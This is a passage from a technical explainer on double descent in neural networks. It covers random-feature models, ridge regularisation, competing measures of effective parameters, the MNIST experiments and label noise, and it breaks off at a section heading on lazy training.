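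For random hidden units, Mei and Montanari also find that the best λ at each width removes the peak. In very wide networks, though, the best λ can be zero. When its input is normally distributed, a ReLU unit's output has a linear part with variance 0.25 and a non-linear remainder with variance about 0.091. In a very wide network, the remainders on different samples are almost uncorrelated, so they add roughly the same amount to every diagonal entry of ΦΦᵀ and little elsewhere. Adding λ has the same effect, so the remainders already act as a penalty.

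This built-in penalty is at least as strong as the best one when the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 0.25/0.091, or about 2.75. Mei and Montanari's more complicated expression for the critical ratio simplifies to this quotient. Any added penalty increases the error of a very wide network above this ratio, while some penalty helps below it. In the ReLU table the ratio is 1, and the best λ lowers the error of the widest networks from 0.50 to 0.41.

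### Earlier discoveries of the peak

The peak appeared in the literature almost thirty years before it was named double descent. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, observed that the pseudoinverse solution could classify its training examples very well but new ones poorly. They linked this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which correspond to the squared singular values of Φ. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) points to another 1989 paper by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier. That paper showed the peak in experiments on artificial data as the number of samples varied, and also showed that regularisation helps.

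Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, for very large N and in particular settings, the pseudoinverse solution improves as soon as n/N moves away from 1 in either direction. In 1998 Raudys and Duin analysed the peak for a linear classifier based on the pseudoinverse. Duin then plotted error against the number of features on real data in 2000. Loog and colleagues find those curves quite similar to the ones that made double descent famous in 2018, but they credit the 2018 work with going well beyond this, since it found the same shape in two-layer networks and random forests. In some of the older experiments, the error of a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, fell steadily without a peak.

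## Random features on 10,000 handwritten digits, and the effective number of parameters

Test error also peaks at N = n when the inputs are real images and the labels contain very little noise. Belkin and colleagues showed this with random features on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They plotted the error against the number of features, which equals the number of output weights when the hidden layer is fixed. Some other ways statisticians count parameters give a very wide network a small count.

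### The digit experiment

Belkin and colleagues drew 10,000 training images at random from the 60,000 in MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness scaled between 0 and 1. The hidden units were random Fourier features, exp(i v·x), as in Chen and Schaeffer's work, with each entry of v drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/5. They trained only the output weights, using least squares up to N = 10,000 hidden units and the minimum-norm solution beyond that. They reported a single run because the results were so consistent.

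As the number of units grew, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the network could not classify new digits. Beyond the peak, accuracy improved quickly and overtook that of the best network below the threshold. The limit of infinitely many units, a kernel machine, did better still. It is an exact fit that a computer can calculate directly from the distances between pairs of images.

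With so little label noise, the peak probably comes from signal that the network doesn't capture, as in the Gaussian model. Belkin and colleagues similarly suggest that near the threshold, the fit has to rely on features only weakly present in the data.

The units and output weights in this experiment are complex numbers. Each sample gives one complex equation and each unit adds one complex unknown, so the threshold is still N = n. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the experiment with real-valued units, cos(v·x), and also found the peak at 10,000 units.

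The target for each image is a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Having ten classes does not change the threshold, because each class has its own system of equations with the same Φ.

The threshold was also at N = 10,000 for the paper's other data sets, each with 10,000 samples: photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN) in 10 classes each, newsgroup posts in 20 classes, and recorded speech (TIMIT) in 48 classes. The speech data gave 480,000 equations, one for each sample and class.

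Random ReLU units gave very similar curves on MNIST and SVHN. On SVHN the computation became unstable near the threshold, so Belkin and colleagues added a ridge penalty of 0.000004.

They also suggest why so few people had noticed the peak. Random Fourier features were used in place of kernel machines to save computation, which they do only when N is much smaller than n. Some analyses recommended a number of features proportional to √n log n, which is about 920 for 10,000 samples if the constant is 1. Regularisation and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is exact, also flatten the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such practices may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

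### The small-norm explanation

Like the test error, the norm of the output weights (the square root of their sum of squares) peaked at N = 10,000 and fell as the network grew further. Belkin and colleagues use this fall to explain the second descent. A wider network has more exact fits to the training data, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. Belkin and colleagues argue that a small norm means a smooth function, and that smooth functions suit most real data.

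An example with ten points on a line and random ReLU units illustrates this. The minimum-norm solution has a norm of about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000, where the fitted curve looks much smoother. Both norms are multiplied by √N, where N is the number of units, to make the two widths comparable. Without this factor, the norm could fall even if the function stayed the same. For example, replacing every unit with two identical copies, each with half the output weight, leaves the function unchanged but divides the unscaled norm by √2.

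The fall in the unscaled norm is weak evidence on its own. If a network gains a unit and keeps its old ones, it can still reproduce every earlier exact fit by giving the new unit a weight of zero. Past the threshold, adding units this way therefore cannot raise the smallest norm among exact fits, whatever happens to the test error.

The norm and the error can move in opposite directions. In the previous section's example with 40 samples and 100 Gaussian features, the minimum-norm solution has an expected error of 0.63. Adding 900 features unrelated to the target lowers the expected squared norm from 0.43 to 0.04, and even the squared norm multiplied by N falls slightly, from 42.7 to 41.7. But the error rises to 0.96, almost as bad as always predicting zero, because the extra features let the fit spread small weights over many directions that carry no signal.

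So a small norm helps only if the norm suits the target. Belkin and colleagues acknowledge this by referring to an appropriate inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some exact fits over others. Their simulation meets this condition by design. It fits 256 samples on a circle with waves of random, mostly low frequency. The target also consists mainly of low frequencies, and the norm penalises high frequencies more heavily. With and without noise, the error peaked at 256 waves and eventually fell below its first minimum as more waves were added.

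They also prove a theorem for noise-free data. Suppose that the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube and that the true function h* belongs to the kernel machine's space of functions. Then, with high probability, any exact fit h in that space differs from h* at every point by less than

A exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

where A and B are constants and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. The exact fit with the smallest norm has the smallest bound. For digits, however, the bound hardly improves with more data. With d = 784, the quantity (n/log n)^(1/d) rises only from 1.002 to 1.009 as n grows from 10 to 10,000. Real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, which may be why the method works so well on them, but the theorem does not cover that case.

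### Effective parameters on the training inputs

With fixed hidden weights, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets:

f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ.

The weights sⱼ(x) depend on the inputs and the hidden units but not on the targets. In the first section's example, a single unit max(x, 0) had samples at x = 1 and x = 2. Least squares gives it the output weight (y₁ + 2y₂)/5, so its predictions are

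- 0.2y₁ + 0.4y₂ at x = 1;
- 0.4y₁ + 0.8y₂ at x = 2.

The classical effective number of parameters, also called degrees of freedom, is the sum over training samples of the weight each sample's target has in its own prediction. In this example the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, the number of units. In general, least squares projects the targets onto the space of possible outputs, and the sum equals the dimension of that space, which is N for N independent units below the threshold.

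From the threshold on, the network fits every training target exactly. Its prediction for each training sample puts a weight of 1 on that sample's target and 0 on all the others, so the effective number of parameters is n, however wide the network becomes. By this measure, the network that cannot classify new digits is as complex as the far better one with many more units.

The classical count was designed for predicting new targets measured at the training inputs, rather than at new inputs. The expected error on these targets equals the expected training error plus 2σ²/n times the count, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of training samples. In the Gaussian model with 100 samples, σ² = 1 and no missing signal, this error is 1.5 for 50 units, 1.98 for 98 units, and 2 from 100 units upwards. On new inputs, the network with 98 units has an error of 99, including the noise in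 the new target.

A second descent is impossible when the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, because all models that fit the training data exactly make identical predictions at those inputs. Much early statistical theory assumed fixed inputs, which Curth and colleagues suggest helps explain why statisticians overlooked double descent for so long.

Ridge regression lowers the classical count gradually. If s₁, s₂, … are now the singular values of Φ, the count is

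s₁²/(s₁² + λ) + s₂²/(s₂² + λ) + …

A direction's term is close to 1 when its singular value is large and close to 0 when it is small. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so the fit has about 1.5 effective parameters instead of 3. In the previous section's example with 100 samples and 100 Gaussian features, the best penalty was λ = 20, which leaves about 64 effective parameters.

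An alternative definition sums the squares of all the weights, including the weights on other samples' targets. For the single ReLU unit this gives 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.64, which is again 1. The two definitions always agree for ordinary least squares, but with a ridge penalty the alternative squares each term of the sum above.

### Effective parameters on unseen inputs

Curth and colleagues apply the sum of squares to new inputs. Their count is n times the average of

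s₁(x)² + s₂(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²

over inputs x that were not in the training set. If a method predicts by averaging the k nearest training targets, each of those targets has weight 1/k, and the count is n/k. A prediction that copies a single target gives n, and one that averages all n targets gives 1. The two-unit network from the first section predicts ½y₁ + ½y₂ at x = 1.5, so its count at that input is 2 × (¼ + ¼) = 1.

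For Gaussian features, the previous section's noise formulas, without the factor σ², give the average sum of the squared weights. With 100 samples, the effective number of parameters is about 11 for both 10 and 1,000 units, and 9,800 for 98 units. It can far exceed the number of samples because the weights don't have to add up to 1 and can be large and of opposite signs.

Two other proposals also use new inputs. In *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021) start with the classical count and add half the difference between Curth's count and the sum of squares on the training inputs. For an exact fit, the result is the average of n and Curth's count.

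Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, define a model's effective number of parameters by comparing it with ordinary least squares on Gaussian features. They train the model on pure noise and measure the gap between its test error and its training error. The effective number of parameters is the number of features at which least squares would have the same gap. It cannot exceed n − 1, because the gap for least squares becomes infinite at n − 1 features.

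For Gaussian features and 100 samples, the four counts are as follows.

| Hidden units N | Training inputs | Curth and colleagues | Luan and colleagues | Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 76 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 545 | 90 |
| 98 | 98 | 9,800 | 4,949 | 98 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 | 606 | 91 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 56 | 41 |

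The three newer counts all peak around the threshold, but they differ for the widest network, which is equivalent to a network with about 10 units only by Curth's count. Luan's count cannot fall below 50 for an exact fit to 100 samples, and Patil's cannot fall below about 38. Both are based on the gap between test and training error, and a network that reproduces the noise in its training targets always has such a gap, even if its predictions on new inputs are excellent.

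Patil and colleagues also define a version of the effective number of parameters that uses the real targets instead of pure noise, so it includes errors from missed signal. For exact fits, this version adds no information about the test error, because the training error is zero. The gap between test and training error then equals the test error, and this count is the test error on another scale.

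### Two ways of adding features

Curth and colleagues argue that the usual double descent plot joins two different experiments. Their simplest case is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average target in each. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for trees, first increasing the number of leaves in one tree until it could grow no further, then averaging more and more full-sized trees. Error is U-shaped or falls steadily as the number of leaves grows, and only falls as the number of trees grows. The second descent begins where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

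For random features the switch is less visible. The minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the rows of Φ, so fitting it is the same as building n new features from the N original ones and solving n equations in n unknowns. In the first section's three-unit example, the second and third units had the same outputs on both samples, and the minimum-norm solution gave each a weight of ½. Fitting just two features, the first unit and the sum of the other two divided by √2, gives the same network, so the third unit changed one of the features without adding a third unknown to the fit.

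The principal components are a natural choice for the new features. They are the combinations of the original features that vary most across the training samples, and they correspond to the largest singular values of Φ. A network can then grow by using more components in the fit or by building the same number of components from more random features. In the ordinary experiment, the number of components rises with N until it reaches n, then stays there while the number of random features continues to increase.

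Curth and colleagues varied the number of components and the number of excess features separately on 10,000 MNIST digits. The error was U-shaped in the number of components when the number of excess features was fixed, but it fell steadily as they added random features to a fixed number of components. They could move the peak to a smaller size or remove it by stopping at fewer than 10,000 components and then adding only random features. Alternating between adding components and adding random features produced several peaks. Some of these networks never fitted the training data exactly but still showed a second descent.

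This shows that a second descent does not require interpolation. But moving the peak requires a different training method, because discarding components is a form of regularisation. With 100 samples and 100 Gaussian features, keeping only the 50 largest singular values reduces the expected error due to noise from infinity to about 0.35σ², but loses about half of the signal. If the fit keeps every component, their number stops growing at exactly N = n, and the peak stays there.

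The re-analysis is also consistent with the explanation based on small singular values. In an appendix, Curth and colleagues show that adding random features increases the singular values of the components, especially the smallest ones. Each component then amplifies noise less, so a fit with the same number of components becomes more stable.

### Whether the new count explains the peak

When Curth and colleagues plot test error against their effective number of parameters instead of N, the second descent disappears. Below the threshold, the points form the usual U. Beyond it, the effective number falls again, so the points turn back towards the left of the plot. They describe this as a return to U-shaped curves that resolves the conflict between double descent and traditional statistics.

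Part of this result is true by definition. In the usual split of the test error into noise, squared bias and variance, Luan and colleagues show that the variance equals

σ² × the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)².

The variance is therefore σ²/n times Curth's count. If noise is the only source of error, the error it adds is proportional to the count for any network with fixed hidden weights. Zhao attributes double descent largely to variance, and to that extent the count peaks because it measures the same thing as the error. The small singular values of Φ still cause the peak.

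Unlike the error curve, the effective number of parameters depends only on the inputs when the hidden units are fixed, so it is the same for all ten digit classes. We can therefore use it to predict how strongly a network will amplify noise before measuring the network's error.

The effective parameter count leaves out the bias, so error plotted against it may not form a U. In the example with 40 samples and 100 features in random order, the network with 20 features has a count of 42 and an expected error of 1.68. With 80 features, the count is almost the same, at 41, but the error is about half, at 0.85. The error rises with the count both below and above the threshold, so this example gives two rising curves, one above the other, instead of a single U.

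The order of the features matters even more. When the most useful ones come first, the best 14 give a count of 22 and an error of 0.079, while all 100 give a count of 27 and an error of 0.63. The points in the MNIST plots do not all lie on one curve either. Curth and colleagues note that extra random features shift the whole U down as well as left.

They suggest choosing the exact fit with the smallest effective number of parameters, and report a small test with boosted trees in which lower counts went with lower error. This can fail because a low count does not guarantee low error. A network that ignores its training data has a count of zero, and adding the 900 irrelevant features from earlier reduces the count from 27 to below 2 while raising the error from 0.63 to 0.96.

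*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) draws a similar distinction for classifiers in general. Every method that fits noisy labels exactly stores the same amount of label noise, just as every exact fit has a classical count of n. They differ in how much of the training sample affects their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this by the entropy of the prediction, which is zero if every training set would give the same prediction and higher if the prediction varies.

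In one example with 4,096 training samples, a nearest-neighbour rule and a random forest both had a training error of 0.001. The entropy was 0.642 bits for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.045 bits for the forest. The nearest-neighbour rule's error rate was 0.125 above the lowest possible rate, and the forest's was 0.005 above it.

Nikolaou also used the measure to choose between large models on 15 real data sets with noisy labels. The extra error from a wrong choice, compared with the best candidate, was 60% lower than when choosing by error on held-out data. Like Curth's count, the method fails when some candidates are too simple to fit the pattern in the data, because their predictions can be stable but wrong.

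### A count based on the curvature of the loss

Neural networks with trained hidden weights do not give predictions that are linear in the targets, so the counts above do not apply directly. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use the Hessian instead, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Their effective dimensionality is

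h₁/(h₁ + z) + h₂/(h₂ + z) + …,

where z is a positive constant. A direction counts if the training data determine the weights in that direction, and hardly counts if moving along it leaves the loss almost unchanged.

Maddox and colleagues report that effective dimensionality tracks double descent in a linear model. They used 200 samples, 20 features that each equalled the target plus noise, and a growing number of features that were pure noise. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the test error and the effective dimensionality fell together.

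Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression. With fixed hidden weights and half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the Hessian is ΦᵀΦ, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Φ. The effective dimensionality is then the classical effective number of parameters for ridge regression, with z in place of λ. As z goes to zero, it approaches the smaller of N and n, so it stays at n beyond the threshold.

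The objection also holds for any fixed positive z. Adding a feature beyond the threshold never lowers a singular value of Φ (see the previous section), so no term of the sum can decrease. The decrease that Maddox and colleagues report must therefore depend on something outside this formula, such as rescaling the features or using a value of z that changes with the number of features.

In a network with trained hidden weights, the Hessian also depends on the weights that training reaches, so the effective dimensionality can fall as the network grows. Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Among the networks with a training loss near zero, wider ones had lower test loss and lower effective dimensionality. They calculated the effective dimensionality from only 100 eigenvalues, so it could not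 exceed 100, but they found a similar pattern in small networks for which they could compute every eigenvalue.

Effective dimensionality can also take different values for the same function. The single ReLU unit with weights (w, b, a) = (2/a, −1/a, a) computes max(2x − 1, 0) for every positive a. On the samples at x = 1 and x = 2, with z = 1, its effective dimensionality is about 1.2 for a = 1 and about 1.9 for a = 10. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation. That restriction does not solve the problem in this example, because both versions have the same three parameters and differ only in their values.

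## A fully trained network on 4,000 handwritten digits

When training adjusts the hidden weights as well as the output weights, the network reaches the threshold at a much smaller width. Belkin and colleagues trained both layers on 4,000 MNIST digits and found the peak in test error near 50 hidden units. With a fixed random hidden layer, the threshold would be at about 4,000 hidden units.

### Forty thousand equations

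With d = 784 and K = 10, the 4,000 images supply nK = 40,000 equations, and each hidden unit adds d + 1 + K = 795 parameters. Each of the ten outputs also has a bias here, so a network with N hidden units has

P = 795N + 10

trainable parameters. That is 39,760 for 50 units and 40,555 for 51. Belkin and colleagues mark the threshold at 40,000 parameters and report that the networks began to interpolate there. The theorem on trained hidden weights guarantees a fit only from 120 units, 12 for each output, so the networks came close to the lower limit.

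The count of 51 units is not exact for these data. Each image's ten targets add up to 1, so once nine outputs fit, the tenth output's weights and bias can be calculated from theirs. That leaves 36,000 equations and 794N + 9 unknowns, so 46 units are enough. Blank pixels raise the count. With 84 of them, as in the earlier example, the original count would rise from 51 units to 57.

Belkin and colleagues minimised the squared error by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction of each step from a small random batch of samples. They trained for up to 6,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged the errors over five runs. As with random features, the test error peaked around the threshold and fell again beyond it. The peak covered only a narrow range of network sizes, and they warn that a study that skips this range can make it seem that larger networks are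 simply better.

### A training method that changed at the threshold

The networks on the two sides of the threshold differed in more than size.

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Those of a smaller trained network, with random weights for the added units | All random |
| Step size | Reduced by 10% every 500 epochs | Fixed |
| End of training | No classification errors left, or 6,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs |

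Belkin and colleagues reused weights because small networks often get stuck at poor solutions that depend on where training starts. A larger network can then have a higher training error than a smaller one, and this variation can hide the curve. With reuse, the training error fell steadily as the networks grew.

But reuse also means that a network just below the threshold has inherited all the training of the networks before it. This extra training could make it fit the peculiarities of the 4,000 images more closely and so raise its test error. The first network above the threshold starts with new weights, which could account for part of the drop after the peak. This effect can't be separated from the effect of size in the main plot because both change at the same point.

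Belkin and colleagues also ran the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every network size. The results varied much more between runs, and the training error no longer fell steadily, but the researchers still found double descent "clearly discernible". So reusing weights did not create the peak, although it may have changed the peak's height and sharpened it. The paper does not say whether this version used the same step sizes and stopping rule throughout.

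Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, repeated the MNIST experiment with the original switch in starting weights and found that the second descent began exactly at the switch. They conclude that double descent in this case "may well be an artifact". The run with random starts, which they do not discuss, is evidence against that conclusion. Their experiment on CIFAR photographs also weakens it, since they used random starts at every width and still found double descent.

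They also propose a measure of complexity that applies to trained hidden layers. It uses the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, which for one output is a row of the Jacobian. The measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the vectors for two different inputs. If the vectors are parallel, any small change in the parameters changes both outputs in a fixed proportion, and the complexity is zero. With fixed hidden weights, the vectors are the rows of Φ. In the first section's example with samples at 1 and 2, the complexity is 0 with one unit, 0.2 with two and 0.33 with three.

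For random features, Allerbo and Schön find that this complexity keeps rising beyond the threshold, so double descent remains when they plot the error against it. For trained networks, they average the complexity over training, giving more weight to the steps that reduce the loss most. This average eventually falls as the width grows, and the second descent disappears from the plot. Like the count used by Curth and colleagues, this measure changes only the horizontal axis, so a network just above the threshold still predicts worse than a much wider one.

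### Correct labels with ten hidden units

A network can label every training image correctly long before it fits the targets. Suppose that for an image of a 3, the network outputs 0.3 for the class "3" and 0.2 for each of the other nine classes. The label is correct, but the squared errors add up to 0.49 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.85, only slightly less than the error of 1 for a network that outputs all zeros.

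Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, measured training error by the number of wrong labels instead of squared error. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all 60,000 MNIST training images, with widths from 2 to 10,000. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and stopped when the network made no errors on the training images or no longer improved. They report that ten or fewer hidden units were enough to reach zero training errors at every sample size.

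| Training images | Equations nK | Width at which 795N + 10 first reaches nK | Width reported as sufficient for correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 13 | 10 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 126 | 10 or fewer |
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 755 | 10 or fewer |

A network with ten units has 7,960 parameters, or one for every 7.5 of the 60,000 labels. The calculation described earlier gave a limit of about 3.8 random two-class labels per weight for wide ReLU networks. If the ten-unit result is right, it depends on images of the same digit resembling one another. It needs confirmation, though, because the ten units would also have had to learn any wrong labels among the 60,000. The original MNIST labels contain a little noise, as Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues note in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025).

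Karakasis and Sidiropoulos saw no peak in test error, which fell steadily with width at every sample size, including around the widths in the third column. They interpret this as seeing only the second descent, since even their small networks were already past the threshold. Their stopping rule may also have helped prevent a peak, because it ends training as soon as the labels are correct, when the outputs can still be far from an exact fit.

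### The largest sample a training method can fit

These results make it hard to define the threshold by counting parameters. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) defines it by how many samples a training procedure can fit. The procedure is everything that turns a data set into a fitted network, including the architecture, the starting weights, the loss and the number of steps. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of samples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of about zero. The threshold is where this number equals n, the number of training samples.

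With fixed random features and squared error, the effective model complexity is N, which agrees with the theorem for a random hidden layer. For a fully trained network with ten hidden units, the parameter count suggests an exact fit to at most 796 digits, because the network has 7,960 parameters and 796 images give the same number of equations. If each digit only needs the correct label, the complexity is at least 60,000 by the result of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos. With 4,000 digits, the same network can therefore be far below the threshold for an exact fit and far above the threshold for correct labels.

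Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that changing the training procedure to raise its effective model complexity improves predictions when that complexity is well below or well above the number of training samples, n, but may make them worse when it is close to n. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) points out that double descent can then appear as network size, training time or other factors vary. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarises Nakkiran and colleagues' work, places the peak in test error where models can barely fit the training set, and reports it for several kinds of deep network trained without regularisation or early stopping.

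The conjecture is informal because it does not specify how close the effective model complexity must be to n. Effective model complexity is also harder to use than a parameter count, because finding it requires training the network on larger and larger samples until it can no longer fit them. Allerbo and Schön describe this as often impossible for very large models.

How many samples a network can fit depends as much on the labels as on the training method. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) found that networks can fit many more samples in practice with correct labels than with random ones. The size of this gap also predicted how well the networks did on new data. Counting parameters can't reveal the gap, because the numbers of equations and unknowns are the same for both kinds of label.

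### The comparison with jammed particles

Physicists had already studied how the threshold depends on the data by comparing a network to a pile of grains that repel each other only on contact. At low density, the grains have enough room not to overlap, so their energy is zero. Above a certain density, some overlaps are unavoidable, so the energy becomes positive and the pile turns rigid, a change known as jamming. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) proposed that a network undergoes a similar transition when it can no longer fit its training set.

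Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, develop the comparison for networks with one output and labels of 1 and −1. Their loss for sample j is

½ max(0, 1 − yⱼ f(xⱼ))².

A sample adds nothing to the loss once its output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. For a label of 1, outputs of 1.3, 0.6 and −0.2 give losses of 0, 0.08 and 0.72. A sample with zero loss is like two grains that don't touch. Adding samples corresponds to adding grains, and adding parameters corresponds to giving the grains more room.

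The comparison leads to an estimate of the threshold. Suppose that training gets stuck at a minimum where m samples still have a positive loss. At a minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. Its second derivatives have two parts:

- one from the slopes of the outputs, which curves the loss upwards in at most m independent directions;
- one from the curvature of the outputs, which in the ReLU networks they measured curves it downwards in about half of the P directions.

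The upward part has to outweigh the downward part, which would require m to be at least P/2. But the loss of a ReLU network also has corners, which can hold the weights in place along another 21% to 25% of directions, so the requirement falls to about P/4. Since m cannot exceed n, training should not get stuck when P is greater than 4n, which puts the threshold at no more than about four parameters per sample.

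This estimate is not a proof, because the share of downward directions comes from measurements and a non-rigorous argument. For tanh, that share was about 0.43 instead of one half. The estimate is still informative because it concerns what training reaches, whereas the theorems on memory capacity show only that a fit exists.

Spigler and colleagues then located the threshold by shrinking large networks until the loss stayed above zero. With random inputs and labels, the number of parameters required grew in proportion to the number of training samples, n. Depth, input dimension and the choice between two common losses made little difference. They also trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with each image reduced to ten numbers. On this task, the threshold was much lower and grew more slowly than n. It may level off for very large samples, in which case a network of fixed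 size could fit any number of digits.

The peak in test error moved with the measured threshold. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST samples of three sizes. When they divided each network's number of parameters by the measured threshold for its sample size, the three peaks lined up. This is good evidence that the peak depends on where training begins to succeed, not on P equaling n. The peak vanished when they used the lowest test error reached during training instead of the final one, for reasons the next section explains.

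Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, extend the idea of a phase transition to training, but only for linear regression. As in earlier sections, the test error diverges at the threshold, and beyond it the fit still depends on the starting weights. The behaviour of trained hidden weights near the threshold is still known mostly from experiments.

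### Training one layer at a time

*Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the peak at N = n remains when training changes the hidden weights. It compares training only the output weights of a two-layer network with training only the hidden weights. The inputs are independent normal numbers, the target is a linear function plus noise, and n, d and N grow in fixed proportions.

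When training changes only the output weights, the error becomes infinite at N = n and falls as N increases further, as Mei and Montanari also found. When training changes only the hidden weights, the error does not depend on the width. This holds for two sizes of starting weights, but for different reasons.

| Trained weights | Starting hidden weights | Peak as the width N varies | Peak as the input dimension d varies |
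|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Random and fixed | At N = n | None |
| Hidden only | Very small | None | At d = n |
| Hidden only | Large | None | None |

With very small starting weights, all the units stay in the range where a smooth activation function is almost a straight line. Their weight vectors also remain nearly parallel to one another. The network then behaves like a linear function of its d inputs, and adding units does not change that. If d is below n, the error is

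σ²d/(n − d),

which is the large-n form of the formula for Gaussian features, with inputs in place of hidden units. The peak has moved from N = n to d = n.

This case also shows that a parameter count can be a poor guide to what a network can fit. With 500 inputs and 1,000 units, the network has half a million hidden weights, but it still cannot fit 1,000 noisy targets when training has almost stopped. Its effective model complexity is about 500.

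With large starting weights, the hidden weights barely move relative to their initial size. The network is then almost linear in the changes to its weights, and the n × Nd Jacobian replaces Φ. For 1,000 samples, 500 inputs and 100 units, the Jacobian has 50,000 columns for 1,000 equations. Two hidden units are enough to give as many columns as equations. Every width in the comparison is far beyond that threshold, so the error has no peak at N = n.

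For the same reason, the result of Ba and colleagues does not contradict the MNIST experiment. With 4,000 images, the peak occurs at 51 hidden units, a ratio N/n of about 0.013. In the limit they study, the ratio at the peak shrinks to zero, as they point out, so the peak lies outside their range. Their result does show that the N = n peak seen with random features does not simply carry over to trained hidden layers.

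The comparison is also limited because Ba and colleagues never train both layers together, and their large starting weights are bigger than those in common use. Their proofs for trained hidden weights require smooth activation functions, and they give only a heuristic argument for ReLU. However, in experiments where the target was a two-layer ReLU network, they again found a peak only when they trained the output weights.

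Wang and Lin (2021), in *Nonasymptotic theory for two-layer neural networks*, cover ReLU networks in which training adjusts all the weights. They penalise the total weight, which Bubeck and colleagues also used, and derive an upper bound on the test error that falls, rises and falls again as the width grows. The bound stops rising at a width of the order of

√(n/(d log n)).

In the illustration with 1,000 samples and six inputs, the bound peaks at about five hidden units, or 40 parameters. A network this small has far too few parameters to fit 1,000 noisy targets exactly, and the penalty discourages exact fits anyway. The bound has the shape of double descent, but its peak is not the interpolation threshold.

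### Label noise and the height of the peak

Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, following the set-up of Belkin and colleagues, and replaced a varying share of the training labels with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the higher the peak in test error. With the original labels the peak was very small, and they attribute it to mistakes in MNIST itself. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, also had higher peaks with more label noise when trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

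The peak with the original labels is very small, whereas random features on MNIST produced a peak large enough to destroy the network's ability to classify. One likely reason is that trained hidden units capture more of the pattern in the digits, leaving less of it to act as noise. The loss may also matter. Umar and colleagues minimised cross-entropy, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. It approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so training never forces them to match fixed targets exactly.

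*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) finds that label noise strengthens the peak and shifts the threshold to larger models. This shift is expected if the threshold is defined by the training procedure, because a network of a given size can fit fewer samples when some labels contradict the pattern in the rest. The paper also stresses that some combinations of network and task produce no peak.

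Umar and colleagues also compared pairs of identical networks trained from different random starts. They found each test image's nearest neighbour using the hidden outputs of one network, then checked how near that neighbour was according to the other network. With noisy labels, the two networks differed most near the peak in test error. In very wide networks, the hidden layers matched almost completely at every noise level, but the ten outputs still differed when the labels were noisy. Wide networks therefore seem to fit wrong labels mainly through their output weights, while their hidden units learn much the same features as they would from correct labels.

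## Training by gradient descent on noisy targets

A two-layer network with a smooth activation function can fit any targets on generic inputs once Nd is about 2n, but this result doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds the fit. This depends largely on the scale of the output weights. If the scale is large, training can reach an exact fit quickly while the hidden weights barely move. A network with small output weights learns the pattern in the data first and cannot fit the noise until those weights have grown.

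### Lazy training

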